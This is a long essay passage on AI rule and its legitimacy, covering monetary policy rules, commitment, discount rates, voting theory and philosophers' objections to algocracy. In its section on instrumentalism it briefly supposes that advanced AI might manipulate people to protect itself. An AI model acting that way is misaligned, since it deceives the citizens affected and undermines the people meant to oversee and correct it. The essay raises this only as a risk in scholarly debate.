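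An AI ruler that never faced an election would have an advantage here, provided that its designers gave the future enough weight. It would build the levee because each dollar spent saves fifteen. But if voters ignore preparedness because they can't see its benefits, an AI that only advised might help, and that would be a much smaller step than letting one rule. It could estimate the damage that each levee had prevented and publish the figure, which would give politicians something to take credit for.

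### From Friedman's computer to an AI chairman

People proposed mechanical rule over money long before machines could plausibly exercise it. In 1960 Milton Friedman argued that the Federal Reserve should increase the money supply by the same percentage every year, enough to keep pace with economic growth. His reason was that he distrusted the Fed's judgement, not that he was thinking of time inconsistency. He blamed the Fed for letting banks collapse between 1929 and 1933, and later for the inflation of the 1970s. At one point he suggested replacing the Fed with a computer. *The Fed Chair Matters Less Than the Rules They Follow* (Michel, 2026) describes the computer's single task as printing the same amount of money each month.

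Friedman's rule depended on a stable relationship between the money people wanted to hold and the size of the economy. That relationship broke down in the 1970s and 1980s, as new financial products and deregulation changed how people kept their money (Bordo 2026, *The Future of Monetarism after Milton Friedman*). Central banks kept missing their targets for money growth, and Friedman wrongly predicted that high inflation would return in the mid-1980s. Central banks gave up the targets and went back to steering interest rates. A computer programmed only to increase the money supply at a fixed rate would have continued to do so, because its instructions didn't cover a breakdown in the relationship.

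The economist John Taylor published a more flexible *policy rule*, a formula that fixes a policy from observed data, in 1993. All the quantities in it are percentages:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is how far production is above or below what the economy can sustain. With inflation at 2% and no gap, the interest rate is 4%. If inflation rises to 4%, the rate rises to 7%. Because the rate rises more than inflation, borrowing becomes more expensive in real terms, which slows spending and brings inflation down.

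Taylor offered his formula for setting interest rates as a guide and never meant a machine to run it. *Beyond the Taylor Rule* (Nakamura, Riblier and Steinsson, 2025) notes that he thought it "practically impossible" to follow the formula mechanically. The paper finds that the formula matches the Fed's decisions fairly well from 1987 until the early 2000s and rather badly for most of the time since. In early 2022, when prices were rising quickly after the pandemic, the Fed's rate was 11.25 percentage points below the one the formula gave, yet inflation came down without a recession.

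Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to credibility. People had seen thirty years of low inflation and expected it to return, so the Fed could safely treat the price rises as temporary. Central banks with worse records raised rates more aggressively and still had more inflation. The comparison covers a small number of countries and one unusual episode, so it isn't conclusive, but it fits the reputation example. It also suggests that a new AI would start at a disadvantage because it would have no record.

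Taylor's formula can also give the wrong answer when its inputs are wrong. Economists widely regard the Fed's policy between 1966 and 1979 as its worst mistake since the Great Depression. Officials had overestimated how much the economy could produce, and the formula, applied to the estimates they had at the time, matches the policy they followed. A machine using it with those estimates would have let inflation rise in much the same way.

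On 21 April 2026, several US senators asked Kevin Warsh, President Trump's nominee to chair the Fed, whether he had promised the president lower interest rates. Warsh denied it. Senator Kevin Cramer thought it odd to expect someone chosen by politicians to have no philosophy. "[W]e should just have an AI Fed chairman," he said, according to the transcript in Rev's *Warsh Confirmation Hearing*. He said it would be completely neutral, other than "the people that put all the information in the algorithms."

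Cramer's remark was probably a joke. His office's press release, *Cramer Questions Federal Reserve Chair Nominee Kevin Warsh at Banking Hearing*, quotes the sentences before and after it but replaces the remark with an ellipsis. Michel, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, also doubted that Cramer was serious but welcomed the idea as close to Friedman's. He thinks the Fed should have to set interest rates by a rule, and that having a rule matters more than its details. Cramer's last sentence, which Michel left out, is the part most relevant to a rule because whoever writes the formula decides how much unemployment the country will accept to keep prices stable.

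### Situations nobody listed

Michel's view that the details matter less is hard to accept when the economy suffers large shocks. Suppose that in the inflation model, after people have signed their contracts, a shock raises or lowers output by 2, with equal probability. A bank bound to zero inflation can't respond to the shock, so the average loss is 4. Under discretion, the average loss is slightly higher, at 4.33. A conservative banker with an *a* of 0.2 reduces the average loss to 3.66.

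The best result comes from a binding rule that responds to the shock, with inflation of 0.67 after a bad shock and −0.67 after a good one. People still expect zero inflation on average, and the loss falls to 3.33. So a rigid rule misses much of what commitment could achieve.

Legislators can write such a rule only for shocks they have thought of. A law might mention oil prices and bank failures but not a pandemic that closes restaurants and leaves factories short of parts. The usual solution is an escape clause that lets officials depart from the rule in exceptional circumstances, but officials then decide what is exceptional, so they regain discretion. Nakamura and colleagues point to the same difficulty in 2021. Nobody can prove at the time that a price rise is temporary, and a central bank that calls it temporary may just be looking for an excuse not to raise rates.

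An AI might offer a middle course between a fixed formula and full discretion. Legislators would set its goals and its method of choosing in advance, and it would apply them to situations that nobody had listed. It could classify a new shock without regard to the next election, so people might believe its classification. Researchers have already trained systems that learn an interest-rate rule instead of using one from a textbook.

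To commit, the AI has to work out which general practice would work best if everyone knew about it beforehand, and then follow that practice even when breaking it would do more good on the day. If it chose whatever was best at the moment, it would be exercising discretion again. In the bank run, it would impose losses on large depositors, although a rescue might be kinder, because bankers would otherwise learn to expect rescues. Designers would have to show that the system behaves this way under pressure, and a few tests in calm conditions would not be enough.

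An AI's decisions would also be harder to check than those made under a simple rule. Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules in a democracy so that everyone could see when a policymaker departed from them. Anyone with a calculator can check an interest rate against Taylor's formula. If a learned system with billions of numerical settings sets a rate of 6%, an outsider cannot tell by looking whether it has followed its rule or somebody has tampered with it. The state could let outsiders run the system and compare the answers, but then bankers could use the same copy to look for the point at which it would rescue them.

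### Who can rewrite the machine

In 1995 the economist Bennett McCallum objected to Rogoff's proposal, and his objection applies equally to AI. He argued that delegation only moves the commitment problem to whoever can change the delegate's instructions. A government that appoints a conservative central banker can later replace her, and it has the same reason to do so as it had to inflate.

In the first version of the model, which has no shocks, suppose parliament installs an AI that always delivers zero inflation. Once people have signed contracts expecting zero, parliament can reduce the loss from 2 to 1.33 by changing the AI's target to 0.67. People can see this coming, so they base their wages on what parliament is likely to do rather than on the AI's current target. If parliament can rewrite the AI overnight, inflation returns to 1 and the loss to 3.

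Defenders of delegation can reply that any rewriting could be delayed. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress could pass laws setting the rules for monetary and tax policy, with each change taking effect only after two years. Parliament is tempted to change policy only because people have already fixed their wages when the change takes effect. Two years' notice would give people time to protest, and most could also renegotiate their wages first. If they all did, output would stay normal and parliament would have no reason to change the target, because the new target of 0.67 would raise the loss from 2 to about 2.44 instead of cutting it to 1.33.

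This works only if people notice the change, since a secret one would make the surprise possible again. Governments can hardly replace a central banker in secret, but a new version of a program may look exactly like the old one. A law would have to require the operators to publish every change and to let outside inspectors check which version is running.

A two-year delay may also be too short for some contracts. A person who has bought a twenty-year government bond cannot renegotiate it, so a heavily indebted government could still gain from inflation announced well in advance. Parliament might repeal the delay itself, so McCallum's objection applies to the delay too. A constitution can slow a repeal but cannot rule it out.

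None of these safeguards requires an AI. A two-year delay would protect a human central banker or Taylor's one-line formula just as well, because the commitment comes from the law. The AI could add a better response to shocks that the law does not mention.

That advantage would matter most in a crisis, when slow procedures are hardest to defend. Kydland and Prescott themselves made an exception for emergencies, and a country with a failing bank can't wait two years to correct a mistaken instruction. But if ministers can declare an emergency and override the AI, they can also use that power to rescue depositors they had promised not to rescue, and depositors will know this when they choose a bank.

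## Who would choose the AI's goals

In the inflation model, someone had to choose the number *a*, which sets how much the central bank cares about output compared with inflation. An AI can find the best policy for any value of *a*, but no data on prices or jobs will show which value is right. Many decisions in a crisis require a similar choice. Two people may agree on exactly what a policy would do to savers and the unemployed and still disagree about adopting it, because one cares more about the unemployed.

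Suppose a household owes 100,000 on a fixed-rate mortgage and a retired teacher owns 100,000 in government bonds. If the central bank lets prices and wages rise by an extra 10%, the debt and the bonds each lose about 9,000 in purchasing power, so the household gains what the teacher loses. If prices and wages fall by 10%, the teacher gains about 11,000 at the household's expense. Holding prices steady is also a choice, since other people may lose their jobs as a result.

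An instruction to maximise national income would not be neutral either, because it gives a pound the same value whoever receives it. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study for the British Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend giving an extra pound for one person 2.4 times the weight of an extra pound for someone with twice the income. Their plausible range allows weights from 2 to about 2.8. A policy might cost a richer person £100 and, after administrative costs, give £45 to someone with half the income. Both calculations would be correct, but the policy would fail with a weight of 2, which values the gain at £90, and pass with a weight of 2.4, which values it at £108.

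### A loss fifty years away

Governments decide how much weight to give the future by choosing a *discount rate*, the percentage by which they mark down future costs and benefits for each year of delay.

Suppose a government can spend 100 now to avert a loss of 1,000 in fifty years. The value of that loss today is

at 1.4%: 1,000 ÷ 1.014⁵⁰ = about 499

at 5%: 1,000 ÷ 1.05⁵⁰ = about 87

The government should spend the money at a discount rate of 1.4% but not at 5%, and the answer changes at about 4.7%. Both calculations assume the same loss on the same date, so even an AI that could predict the next fifty years perfectly would need a discount rate to decide, and telling it to "think long-term" would not specify one.

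Economists often build the rate from a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = pure time preference + *m* × growth

Growth is the yearly rise in consumption per person, and *m* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. *Pure time preference* further reduces the weight given to people's welfare simply because they live later. At 0.1% a year, the welfare of someone alive in a century counts for about 90% as much as that of someone alive today, and at 0.5% it counts for 61%. An AI might forecast growth better than economists do, but pure time preference is a moral judgement, and *m* is partly one too.

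This formula was central to a dispute about climate change. In 2006 a review for the British government, led by the economist Nicholas Stern, called for deep and immediate cuts in emissions. He set pure time preference at 0.1%, to allow only for the chance that humanity dies out. With *m* at 1 and growth at 1.3%, the discount rate came to 1.4%, which *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) describes as much lower than the rates in traditional climate models.

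William Nordhaus, who had earlier described the political business cycle, agreed with Stern that emissions should fall and that carbon should cost more, but he favoured modest cuts at first and steeper ones later, when the world would be richer. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), he argued that Stern's case for urgency depended on a near-zero rate of time preference. In one of Stern's high-damage scenarios, warming cost less than 1% of world output in 2050, 2.9% in 2100 and 13.8% in 2200, so most of the harm was far in the future, where the rate of time preference matters most.

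To show where Stern's assumptions led, Nordhaus imagined that scientists had found a flaw in the climate that would cost 0.01% of output every year from 2200 onwards. Stern's method would justify paying 15% of the world's consumption today, about $7 trillion, to remove it. Nordhaus called this "completely absurd". But this is a moral judgment, and a defender of Stern could answer that a small loss to every future generation adds up to a very large one.

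Nordhaus also made a seemingly more neutral argument, that economists cannot choose pure time preference and *m* independently because together they have to match observed growth and returns on investment. But those returns reflect the choices of living people with money to invest. People born in 2150 cannot take part in today's markets, so it takes a moral argument to show that market rates are a fair guide to what we owe them.

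Nordhaus allowed for more than one defensible view. A society might aim to leave each generation at least as much capital as the last one had, or it might prepare for the worst by stockpiling grain and vaccines. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, defended discounting on moral grounds, drawing on a tradition that goes back to David Hume and allows people to care more about those close to them. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's very low rate but thought economists were much less sure of the right rate than the debate suggested.

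Experts still disagree. Freeman and Groom consider both 0% and 0.5% plausible for pure time preference and recommend 0.5%. They also want the Treasury to publish the undiscounted costs and benefits of projects that affect later generations, so that people can discuss fairness separately. Parashuraman reports for Reuters that the Treasury will cut its main discount rate from 3.5% to 3%. Some of the reasons for a lower rate are factual. For example, the old rate assumed growth of 2% a year, and Freeman and Groom think 1.5% is more realistic.

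In the United States, the official discount rate has changed with the government. The Biden administration adopted 2% in 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025) records that the White House budget office withdrew that guidance in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, which uses 3% and 7%. EDGI, a group that tracks changes to government websites and opposes this change, reports in *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* that the environment agency has told its staff to use the old rates. A loss of 1,000 in fifty years is worth 372 today at 2% and 34 at 7%. An AI following official guidance would have averted the loss in 2024, but a year later it would have found that the project was worth its cost at 3% and not at 7%.

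### Goals from citizens, means from the machine

One response is to have citizens choose the goals, including the discount rate and the weight given to poorer people's gains, and have the AI find the best means. Many countries already divide monetary policy in a similar way, with the government setting an inflation target and an independent central bank deciding how to meet it.

The AI company Anthropic trains its models to follow a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In *Public Constitutional AI*, the law professor Abiri (2024) objects that a company drafting such a list asks the public to trust it with political choices. He would have citizens draft the principles through hearings, assemblies and online consultations, and would require or strongly encourage developers to train their models on them.

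This answers who should write the goals, but people may not be able to write them before they have seen the means of achieving them. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, whom Nordhaus quotes, warned in 1965 against choosing a discount rate before knowing what it would imply, and the same warning applies to most political goals.

Suppose a country has a national income and a government debt of 1,000 billion each. Its citizens vote to reduce the debt as a share of income, with the smallest possible loss of income, and the government considers cutting spending by 50 billion. If each billion of cuts shrinks the economy by half a billion, income falls to 975 billion. The state loses about 10 billion in taxes, so the debt falls by 40 billion, to 98.5% of income. But if each billion of cuts shrinks the economy by 1.5 billion, income falls to 925 billion and the debt rises to 106% of income, because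 the economy has shrunk faster than the debt. Ministers who guess wrong could raise the ratio they meant to lower, so an AI with a better estimate would help them.

Now suppose the cuts would work, and the AI reports that closing rural hospitals would reduce national income the least, slightly less than a tax on large fortunes would. Following its instructions, the AI closes the hospitals. Voters are furious, because they never meant to value a small gain in national income above a hospital, but nobody had asked them to compare the two. They amend the goal to protect hospitals, and the AI raises the pension age instead. Roofers and nurses then point out that they can't do their jobs at seventy. By then some voters may decide that the debt target wasn't worth pursuing. Others may object to a policy in itself, such as breaking a promise to pensioners, even if it costs little.

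A defender of the division of labour could propose repeating the process several times. The AI would show who pays under each option, citizens would revise their goals, and the AI would try again. That could work well for an annual budget, but the AI would then be an adviser, and citizens would make the important decisions. In the bank run, there is only a weekend to decide. Unless voters had foreseen the exact question, the AI would have to guess what they would have wanted, so it would choose more of the goals in a fast crisis. This would happen even if the AI followed its instructions faithfully. It might also pursue goals that nobody intended.

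### Adding up what people want

If an AI has to guess what citizens want, it needs a way to combine wishes that conflict. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, give an example with seven voters and three candidates. Here are the same rankings with crisis policies in place of the candidates:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
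| 4 | Spending cuts | Higher taxes | Inflation |
| 2 | Higher taxes | Inflation | Spending cuts |
| 1 | Inflation | Higher taxes | Spending cuts |

If the policy with the most first choices wins, the country gets spending cuts. Another common method gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. Taxes then win with nine points, against eight for cuts and four for inflation. If inflation is taken off the list, cuts win under both methods, because four voters prefer cuts to taxes and three prefer taxes to cuts. Removing the least popular policy changes the winner under the points system even though nobody has changed their mind about cuts or taxes, so whoever draws up the list has some power over the result.

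Voting on two policies at a time avoids this problem, but every policy can then lose to another. Suppose one voter ranks cuts above taxes above inflation, another ranks taxes above inflation above cuts, and a third ranks inflation above cuts above taxes. Two of the three prefer cuts to taxes, two prefer taxes to inflation, and two prefer inflation to cuts.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no cleverer method escapes such trouble. When there are at least three options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

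- It produces a consistent ranking, without circles, whatever people's own rankings are.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- There is no one person whose preferences always prevail.

More computing power cannot get around Arrow's theorem, because the theorem is mathematically proven. An AI that combines people's rankings will break at least one of the theorem's conditions, and its designers will have chosen which. But parliaments and elections face the same limit, so the theorem is no reason to prefer them to an AI.

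Despite Arrow's theorem, majority voting gives a consistent answer if voters disagree only about how much to spend and each likes an option less the further it is from her favourite amount. The theorem also covers only choices based on rankings. A machine that knew how much each person stood to gain or lose, on a common scale, could add up the gains and subtract the losses. This would be an advantage over voting, because ballots don't provide that information. However, someone would have to decide what counts as an equal gain for two different people, and anyone who knew that strong feelings count for more would have a reason to exaggerate.

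### Habits, personal bots and summaries

Susskind's "data democracy" is appealing because votes are rare and carry little detail, while everyday behaviour produces a constant stream of data. Lechterman objects that behaviour is a poor guide to what people value. Someone who scrolls through bad news until two in the morning may wish she didn't. A bank run is an even clearer case. Depositors withdraw their savings only to avoid being last in the queue, but a system that treated withdrawals as votes would count them as support for the bank's failure.

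Defenders can reply that votes also express impulse and ignorance, and that the system could ask people which of their habits they approve of. Asking would help, but the system would then no longer be inferring wishes directly from behaviour. It also wouldn't answer Lechterman's other objection, that some people want to dominate or abuse others even after reflection. If the system ignores those wishes, somebody has to decide which ones to ignore.

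*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) describes a plan much like Hidalgo's personal bots. Each citizen's agent would read every bill and vote on it, and the citizen could step in at any time. The state would learn far more from these votes than from one vote for a candidate every few years. Lavi accepts that people may hold careless opinions when they bear no responsibility for the results, and would protect basic principles with a constitution that is hard to change. Lavi worries most that the plan needs leaders who would build such a system and then give up their own power.

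In a crisis, bots would also have to vote on questions few citizens have ever considered, such as whether a failed bank's bondholders should lose money before its large depositors do. A bot would have to infer its owner's answer from her other opinions, perhaps from something she once wrote about bankers, and the result might depend more on the underlying model than on her views. If millions of bots ran on the same model, their votes could all lean the same way, and the count would look like a strong majority.

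Both plans also leave out discussion, which can change what people want. In deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, a random sample of citizens answers questions, studies the subject, argues about it in small groups and then answers again. Their answers can change, so a machine that predicts opinions from old data may miss the views people would hold after hearing the other side.

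AI could help with the discussion itself. In the Habermas Machine, a system built at Google DeepMind, participants write their opinions and a language model drafts statements the group might accept. Other models predict how each participant would rank the drafts, a voting method picks the winner, and participants can then revise their views. A Harvard team's method, generative social choice, produces several statements instead of one. To represent 100 people with five statements, it finds one that suits 20 of them, sets those people aside and repeats this with the rest. The team proved that this method gives any large enough like-minded group a statement representing it.

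Yet people in the Harvard study liked statements that a language model wrote directly, without this procedure, about as much. Approval alone therefore can't show which summary represents a group most faithfully. Revel and Pénigaud, who describe both systems, doubt that there is one true collective will, because the result always depends on the procedure. They would use such summaries to guide public debate, never as binding decisions. Dependence on procedure can't be the whole reason for this limit, since election results depend on procedure too and are still binding. Their better reason is that a ruler who claimed to know perfectly what the people wanted could silence opponents in the name of a will they supposedly share.

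### Whether a machine could know what is just

Lechterman's algocrat, an AI ruler that judges for itself what is just, would read everything that exists in digital form. Much of that material reflects the prejudices of the people who had the power to write and preserve it. Lechterman replies that a truly intelligent system would also have read the criticism of those prejudices and could correct for them. Arrow's theorem would not apply, because the algocrat would not be combining citizens' rankings. But it might then overrule something that every citizen wanted.

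This plan assumes that questions about justice have answers to discover. If claims about justice only express the attitudes of a person or a culture, the algocrat would learn many attitudes without learning which were correct, and its training would determine which it adopted. If there are moral truths, or conclusions that every careful thinker would eventually reach, a better thinker might get closer to them. Philosophers have not settled which view is right. The algocrat could hedge by giving some weight to Stern's view of future generations and some to Beckerman and Hepburn's, but it would need a reason for choosing those weights.

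Good arguments against slavery existed long before most governments abolished it, but self-interest stopped many people from accepting them. An AI with no stake in slavery might have rejected it sooner, but a government of slave owners would probably have decided that the AI was faulty and retrained it. Meehl could check his formulas against students' actual grades, but nobody has a list of correct answers about justice. Testing an AI against present opinion would count its correct answers as errors wherever that opinion was wrong.

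Some checks don't need such a list. In experiments by Cheung and colleagues, rewording a moral question could reverse a language model's answer. When the choice is the same, at least one of the two answers must be wrong. People can also judge an argument without trusting whoever makes it. Nordhaus imagined a flaw in the climate system to show readers what Stern's time preference implied, and an AI could look for many more such cases while serving only as an adviser. Citizens would need an algocrat to rule only where its arguments had failed to persuade them, and in those cases they could hardly tell a moral discovery from a mistake.

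## The objection from legitimacy

Even if an AI governed a country better than its politicians did, by a standard that everyone accepted, that alone would not give it the right to govern. The philosopher David Estlund calls it the *expert/boss fallacy* to think that people who know best may therefore give orders. A doctor may be right that her neighbour should stop smoking, but that does not entitle her to confiscate his cigarettes.

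Estlund had human experts in mind. The case for epistocracy, as he reconstructs it before rejecting it, goes like this:

1. Some political outcomes are better than others, whoever brings them about, and we should judge a way of making decisions by its outcomes.
2. In any society, some people know better than the rest what the good outcomes are.
3. If so, decisions are more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the power.
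4. So a society should expect more legitimate decisions if it concentrates power in the hands of those who know most.

Estlund denies the third step. He holds that power over people needs a justification that they can understand and could not reasonably reject, and people can reasonably disagree about who is wise. If only those who pass an exam may vote, somebody has to write the exam, and the people who pass may share prejudices that it doesn't detect.

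The political scientist Robert Dahl objected to rule by the wise on the more practical ground that no group of humans has ever shown the knowledge and virtue it requires. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a very capable AI might have the required knowledge. That would answer half of Dahl's objection, but Estlund's would still apply.

Somebody would also have to decide which model is wisest. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment that gave four language models dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. All four usually chose to divert a runaway trolley from five people toward one. But when saving the five meant pushing a man off a bridge, or sacrificing a patient who would otherwise have lived, Claude was very reluctant and the other three were not. Thoughtful people also disagree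 about such cases, so a country that appointed the "wisest" model would be taking a side in a moral dispute.

### Danaher's argument

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), turned Estlund's worry into an argument about algorithms, though not about a computer that seizes power. He uses "algocracy" broadly enough to include a tax office that audits whoever its software picks, even if an official signs every letter.

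Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedure. If only results mattered, a court could mistreat a witness whenever this made the verdict more accurate. If only procedure mattered, nobody could object to a respectful process that predictably ended in disaster. His argument concerns the procedural half:

1. Legitimate ways of making public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
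2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces people's opportunities to do either.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse. People used to store similar goods together, so a worker who knew the system could find anything. Amazon's software instead assigns each item to any free shelf, so a novel may end up next to a saucepan. This method wastes less and fills orders faster. The workers know this is its purpose, but they can't find anything unless the software gives them a route. Danaher fears that governments could gradually reach the same position by adopting one useful system after another, until nobody could find their way around those systems without help.

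Danaher argues that citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors behind a decision, though they don't need to read the code. A critic might say that taxpayers need to know only that the software looks for likely evaders, not which details in a tax return lead it to flag someone. Danaher answers that a state that respects its citizens as equals can't use force against them when they know only the software's purpose.

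Danaher thinks governments could in principle buy software that people understand, but that this would be very hard in practice. Companies protect their methods as trade secrets, and tax offices don't want evaders to learn how to avoid an audit. Systems that learn from data derive their rules from it, and even their programmers may be unable to explain those rules. A decision also often depends on many programs that different teams wrote at different times, so understanding one of them doesn't explain the result.

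The first premise is the more doubtful one. Few voters can follow the models that a central bank uses to set interest rates, yet most people don't consider the rates illegitimate. Danaher admits that citizens already defer to experts, but he calls this a compromise that we should give up if we could. His standard therefore also counts against existing governments, and an AI does worse by it only if it makes decisions harder to understand than they are now.

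A less demanding standard would avoid this result. According to *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, reasonably competent members of a community must be able to tell that those in power are using their power legitimately. An economist who has never run the central bank's model can still check whether the bank kept to its mandate and tell everyone else. An AI could meet this standard, but only if people independent of its makers could check its work.

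### Resistance and accommodation

If the threat is real, people could refuse to use such systems and dismantle those already in place. The writer Evgeny Morozov has called for something like this, including sabotage. Danaher doubts that resistance would work, because the devices that supply the data are everywhere and people barely notice them. He also thinks resistance would often be wrong. Tax offices, for example, have too few staff to spot every connection between accounts without such systems, and the evasion they miss costs hospitals and schools money.

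Resisting algorithms could even make procedures less fair. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that police officers and border guards who decide whom to search have unconscious biases, which designers could leave out of an algorithm. He suspects that some people in the majority prefer human officials because they expect those officials to leave them alone. Danaher doesn't fully accept this argument, because programmers can build their own biases into code. But he accepts that an algorithm might treat people more fairly even if its decisions are harder to explain, and someone who resists all algorithms gives up that fairness.

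The alternative is to keep the algorithms and find some other way for people to take part. Danaher considers four proposals.

The most familiar safeguard is human review. A European directive of 1995 gave people a right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions, and the regulation that replaced it contains a similar right. But reviewers can do little to check a decision they don't understand. If only specialists understand it, judges and citizens will have to trust the specialists, and the result is the rule by experts that Estlund objected to.

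Danaher once suggested drugs or implants that improve people's thinking, but he now argues that even a population of geniuses couldn't follow a calculation with billions of data points. Another proposal, from the engineer Steve Mann, is for citizens to record officials just as officials record them. Such recordings might catch an official who lies, but they can't show how a dozen interacting programs produced a decision.

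The last proposal is to give every citizen an AI of her own to interpret the government's. Danaher's doubt about this comes from chess. When he was writing, teams of humans and computers played better than either alone, but the best teams did not have the strongest human players, because strong players overruled the computer too often. He worries that citizens would learn to defer to their assistants in the same way and become recipients of advice. A citizen can now ask a chatbot to explain a tax rule at almost no cost, which makes the proposal much less far-fetched than it was in 2016. But a handful of companies build the best chatbots, so she still depends on experts she can't check. (Danaher also mentions merging human minds with the machines, and wonders whether there would be any individual citizens left to take part.)

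He ends up favouring a law that would allow only systems the ablest humans could review, combined with better thinking and education to bring more people up to that level. He isn't optimistic that those improvements would come in time.

### Whether opacity is wrong in itself

Suppose a minister closes a bank and refuses to say why. Danaher would object that the depositors can't understand the decision. In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues instead that opacity makes a government illegitimate only by leading rulers to neglect their duties to the public and violate its rights. The depositors can't use their right to challenge the decision if they don't know the grounds for it, and the minister may be hiding a favour to a friend who owns a rival bank.

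Volkov then argues that algorithms do not seem to have such duties, at least not in the way human rulers do. If so, the standards of legitimacy that philosophers worked out for human governments apply to algorithms with less force. He thinks critics of rule by algorithm need better reasons for calling it illegitimate, though he doesn't infer that it would be legitimate. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) makes a related complaint, that critics of automated decisions often appeal to legitimacy without engaging with what political philosophers have written about it.

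Volkov is probably right that a program owes nobody anything. But the depositors' right to challenge the closure is a right against the state, which keeps its duties when it buys software. If a hospital's drug pump gives a patient the wrong dose, the patient still has a claim, even though pumps have no obligations. The people who installed the AI would still owe the depositors a hearing, and they couldn't give one without understanding the AI's decisions. Albania's Constitutional Court reasoned similarly about Diella when it held that the official with the legal power remains responsible. Volkov's argument is strongest against an AI that rules without appeal and has no state behind it, though even there people had to give it the power at some point.

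### If results are what justify democracy

Political philosophers mostly agree that a well-functioning democracy has the best claim to make binding decisions, but they disagree about why. Lechterman invented his algocrat largely to test their reasons.

*Instrumentalism about democracy* is the view that democracy is justified only by the results it tends to produce, such as peace, prosperity and respect for human rights. An instrumentalist can object that today's AI is biased and open to hacking, and that more advanced AI might manipulate people to protect itself. Lechterman replies that these are reasons to wait, and that once engineers had solved such problems and the algocrat governed better than any democracy, a consistent instrumentalist would have to accept a moral obligation to hand over power.

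The instrumentalist can also argue that taking part in politics has good effects of its own. John Stuart Mill thought that people who share in public decisions learn to weigh interests other than their own, and the philosopher Cristina Lafont warns that citizens without a direct role may lose interest in public affairs. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, argues that a large and varied group of people deliberating together can do better than any single expert. It is unclear whether such a group could also do better than an AI, since the experts in her argument are humans who think in broadly the same way as everyone else. If the algocrat still produced better results with these benefits counted, the instrumentalist would have no objection left.

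Rost's better reply is that nobody could find out whether the AI had produced better results. She calls the appeal to results the strongest case for AI government, but argues that it leads to a regress. People can trust the results only if they can measure them, and they need to know that the measures capture what they care about. The unemployment rate, for instance, falls if the government moves people without jobs onto disability benefit. A parliament may notice this trick when a minister tries it. If the AI understood the economy far better than everyone else, it might be the only one able to tell when a measure had become meaningless, and people would have to take its word that it was governing well.

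So instrumentalism supports the algocrat only if a condition holds. People could check that condition for a modest AI, but perhaps not for the very powerful one that was supposed to make democracy obsolete.

### Equality under a machine

Egalitarians value democracy whatever its results. They object that giving some citizens more power than others treats those citizens as wiser or more important, while equal votes treat everyone as equals. This is a good objection to kings and to extra votes for graduates. Lechterman doubts that it works against the algocrat, which is not a member of society and does not live in luxury or expect deference. Its superior intelligence would not be in dispute, and no citizen would rank above another.

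But somebody builds the machine, owns it and chooses its settings. Danaher considers this reply and finds it no comfort, because if a group of experts really controls the system, citizens live under epistocracy after all. An official who could lower the algocrat's discount rate from 5% to 1.4% would decide how much today's taxpayers sacrifice for people not yet born, and no other citizen would have anything like that power. The platforms that already govern parts of people's lives show how this can look. As *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) observes, they have authority over "users", who get a contract in return but no membership or representation. (The wider danger, that whoever controls powerful AI could dominate everyone else, belongs to a later section.)

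A defender could answer that the state should own the machine and citizens should vote on its settings. That would restore equality, but only because citizens had equal votes, and the more settings they voted on, the less the machine would rule.

Suppose instead that nobody controls the algocrat, so that everyone really is equal under it. The subjects of a foreign emperor may also be equal to each other, but most people wouldn't value that equality much. The philosopher Philip Pettit explains what is missing with his idea of *non-domination*. On his view, people are unfree whenever someone has the power to interfere with them as he pleases, even if he never uses it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Rost concludes that even a perfectly benevolent AI would dominate its citizens if they had no effective control over it.

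Lechterman's defender might say that only persons can dominate, and that living under the algocrat would be more like living under the weather. The comparison seems weak because the algocrat would consider several ways of covering a bank's losses and choose who pays, whereas a storm doesn't select its victims. It would also be hard to tell whether the algocrat was treating people as equals. The philosopher Thomas Christiano holds that people must be able to see that their institutions treat them equally. If the algocrat taxed two similar towns at different rates for reasons that nobody could follow, people in the more heavily taxed town would have no way of knowing whether they had been treated fairly.

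### Laws of our own making

Another reason to value democracy is self-rule. Even if the algocrat governed justly and placed no citizen above another, its laws would not come from the people who live under them. Lechterman reports the view that people would then feel alienated from their society, because they couldn't see it as something they had made. He isn't sure how much this matters, since many people might gladly accept some alienation in return for much less injustice.

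It is also unclear how much self-rule democracies provide. One vote among millions almost never changes a result, and a voter whose party always loses may live her whole life under laws she opposed. An experiment by Engel and two colleagues suggests that people may want influence mostly for what it gets them. Participants earned money through a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax. By default, chance decided which of ten organisations received the tax, but participants could pay for a vote on it. The more influence they could have, the more they paid for it and the more honestly they paid the tax.

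Engel concludes that the participants were buying influence to send the money where they wanted it to go, although their behaviour looks like a taste for self-rule. Most of them also believed, correctly, that others would vote for organisations the participants themselves found acceptable. They were mostly students giving small sums to good causes, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would feel if they lost the vote. It also can't show whether self-rule is valuable, only what these people seemed to want it for.

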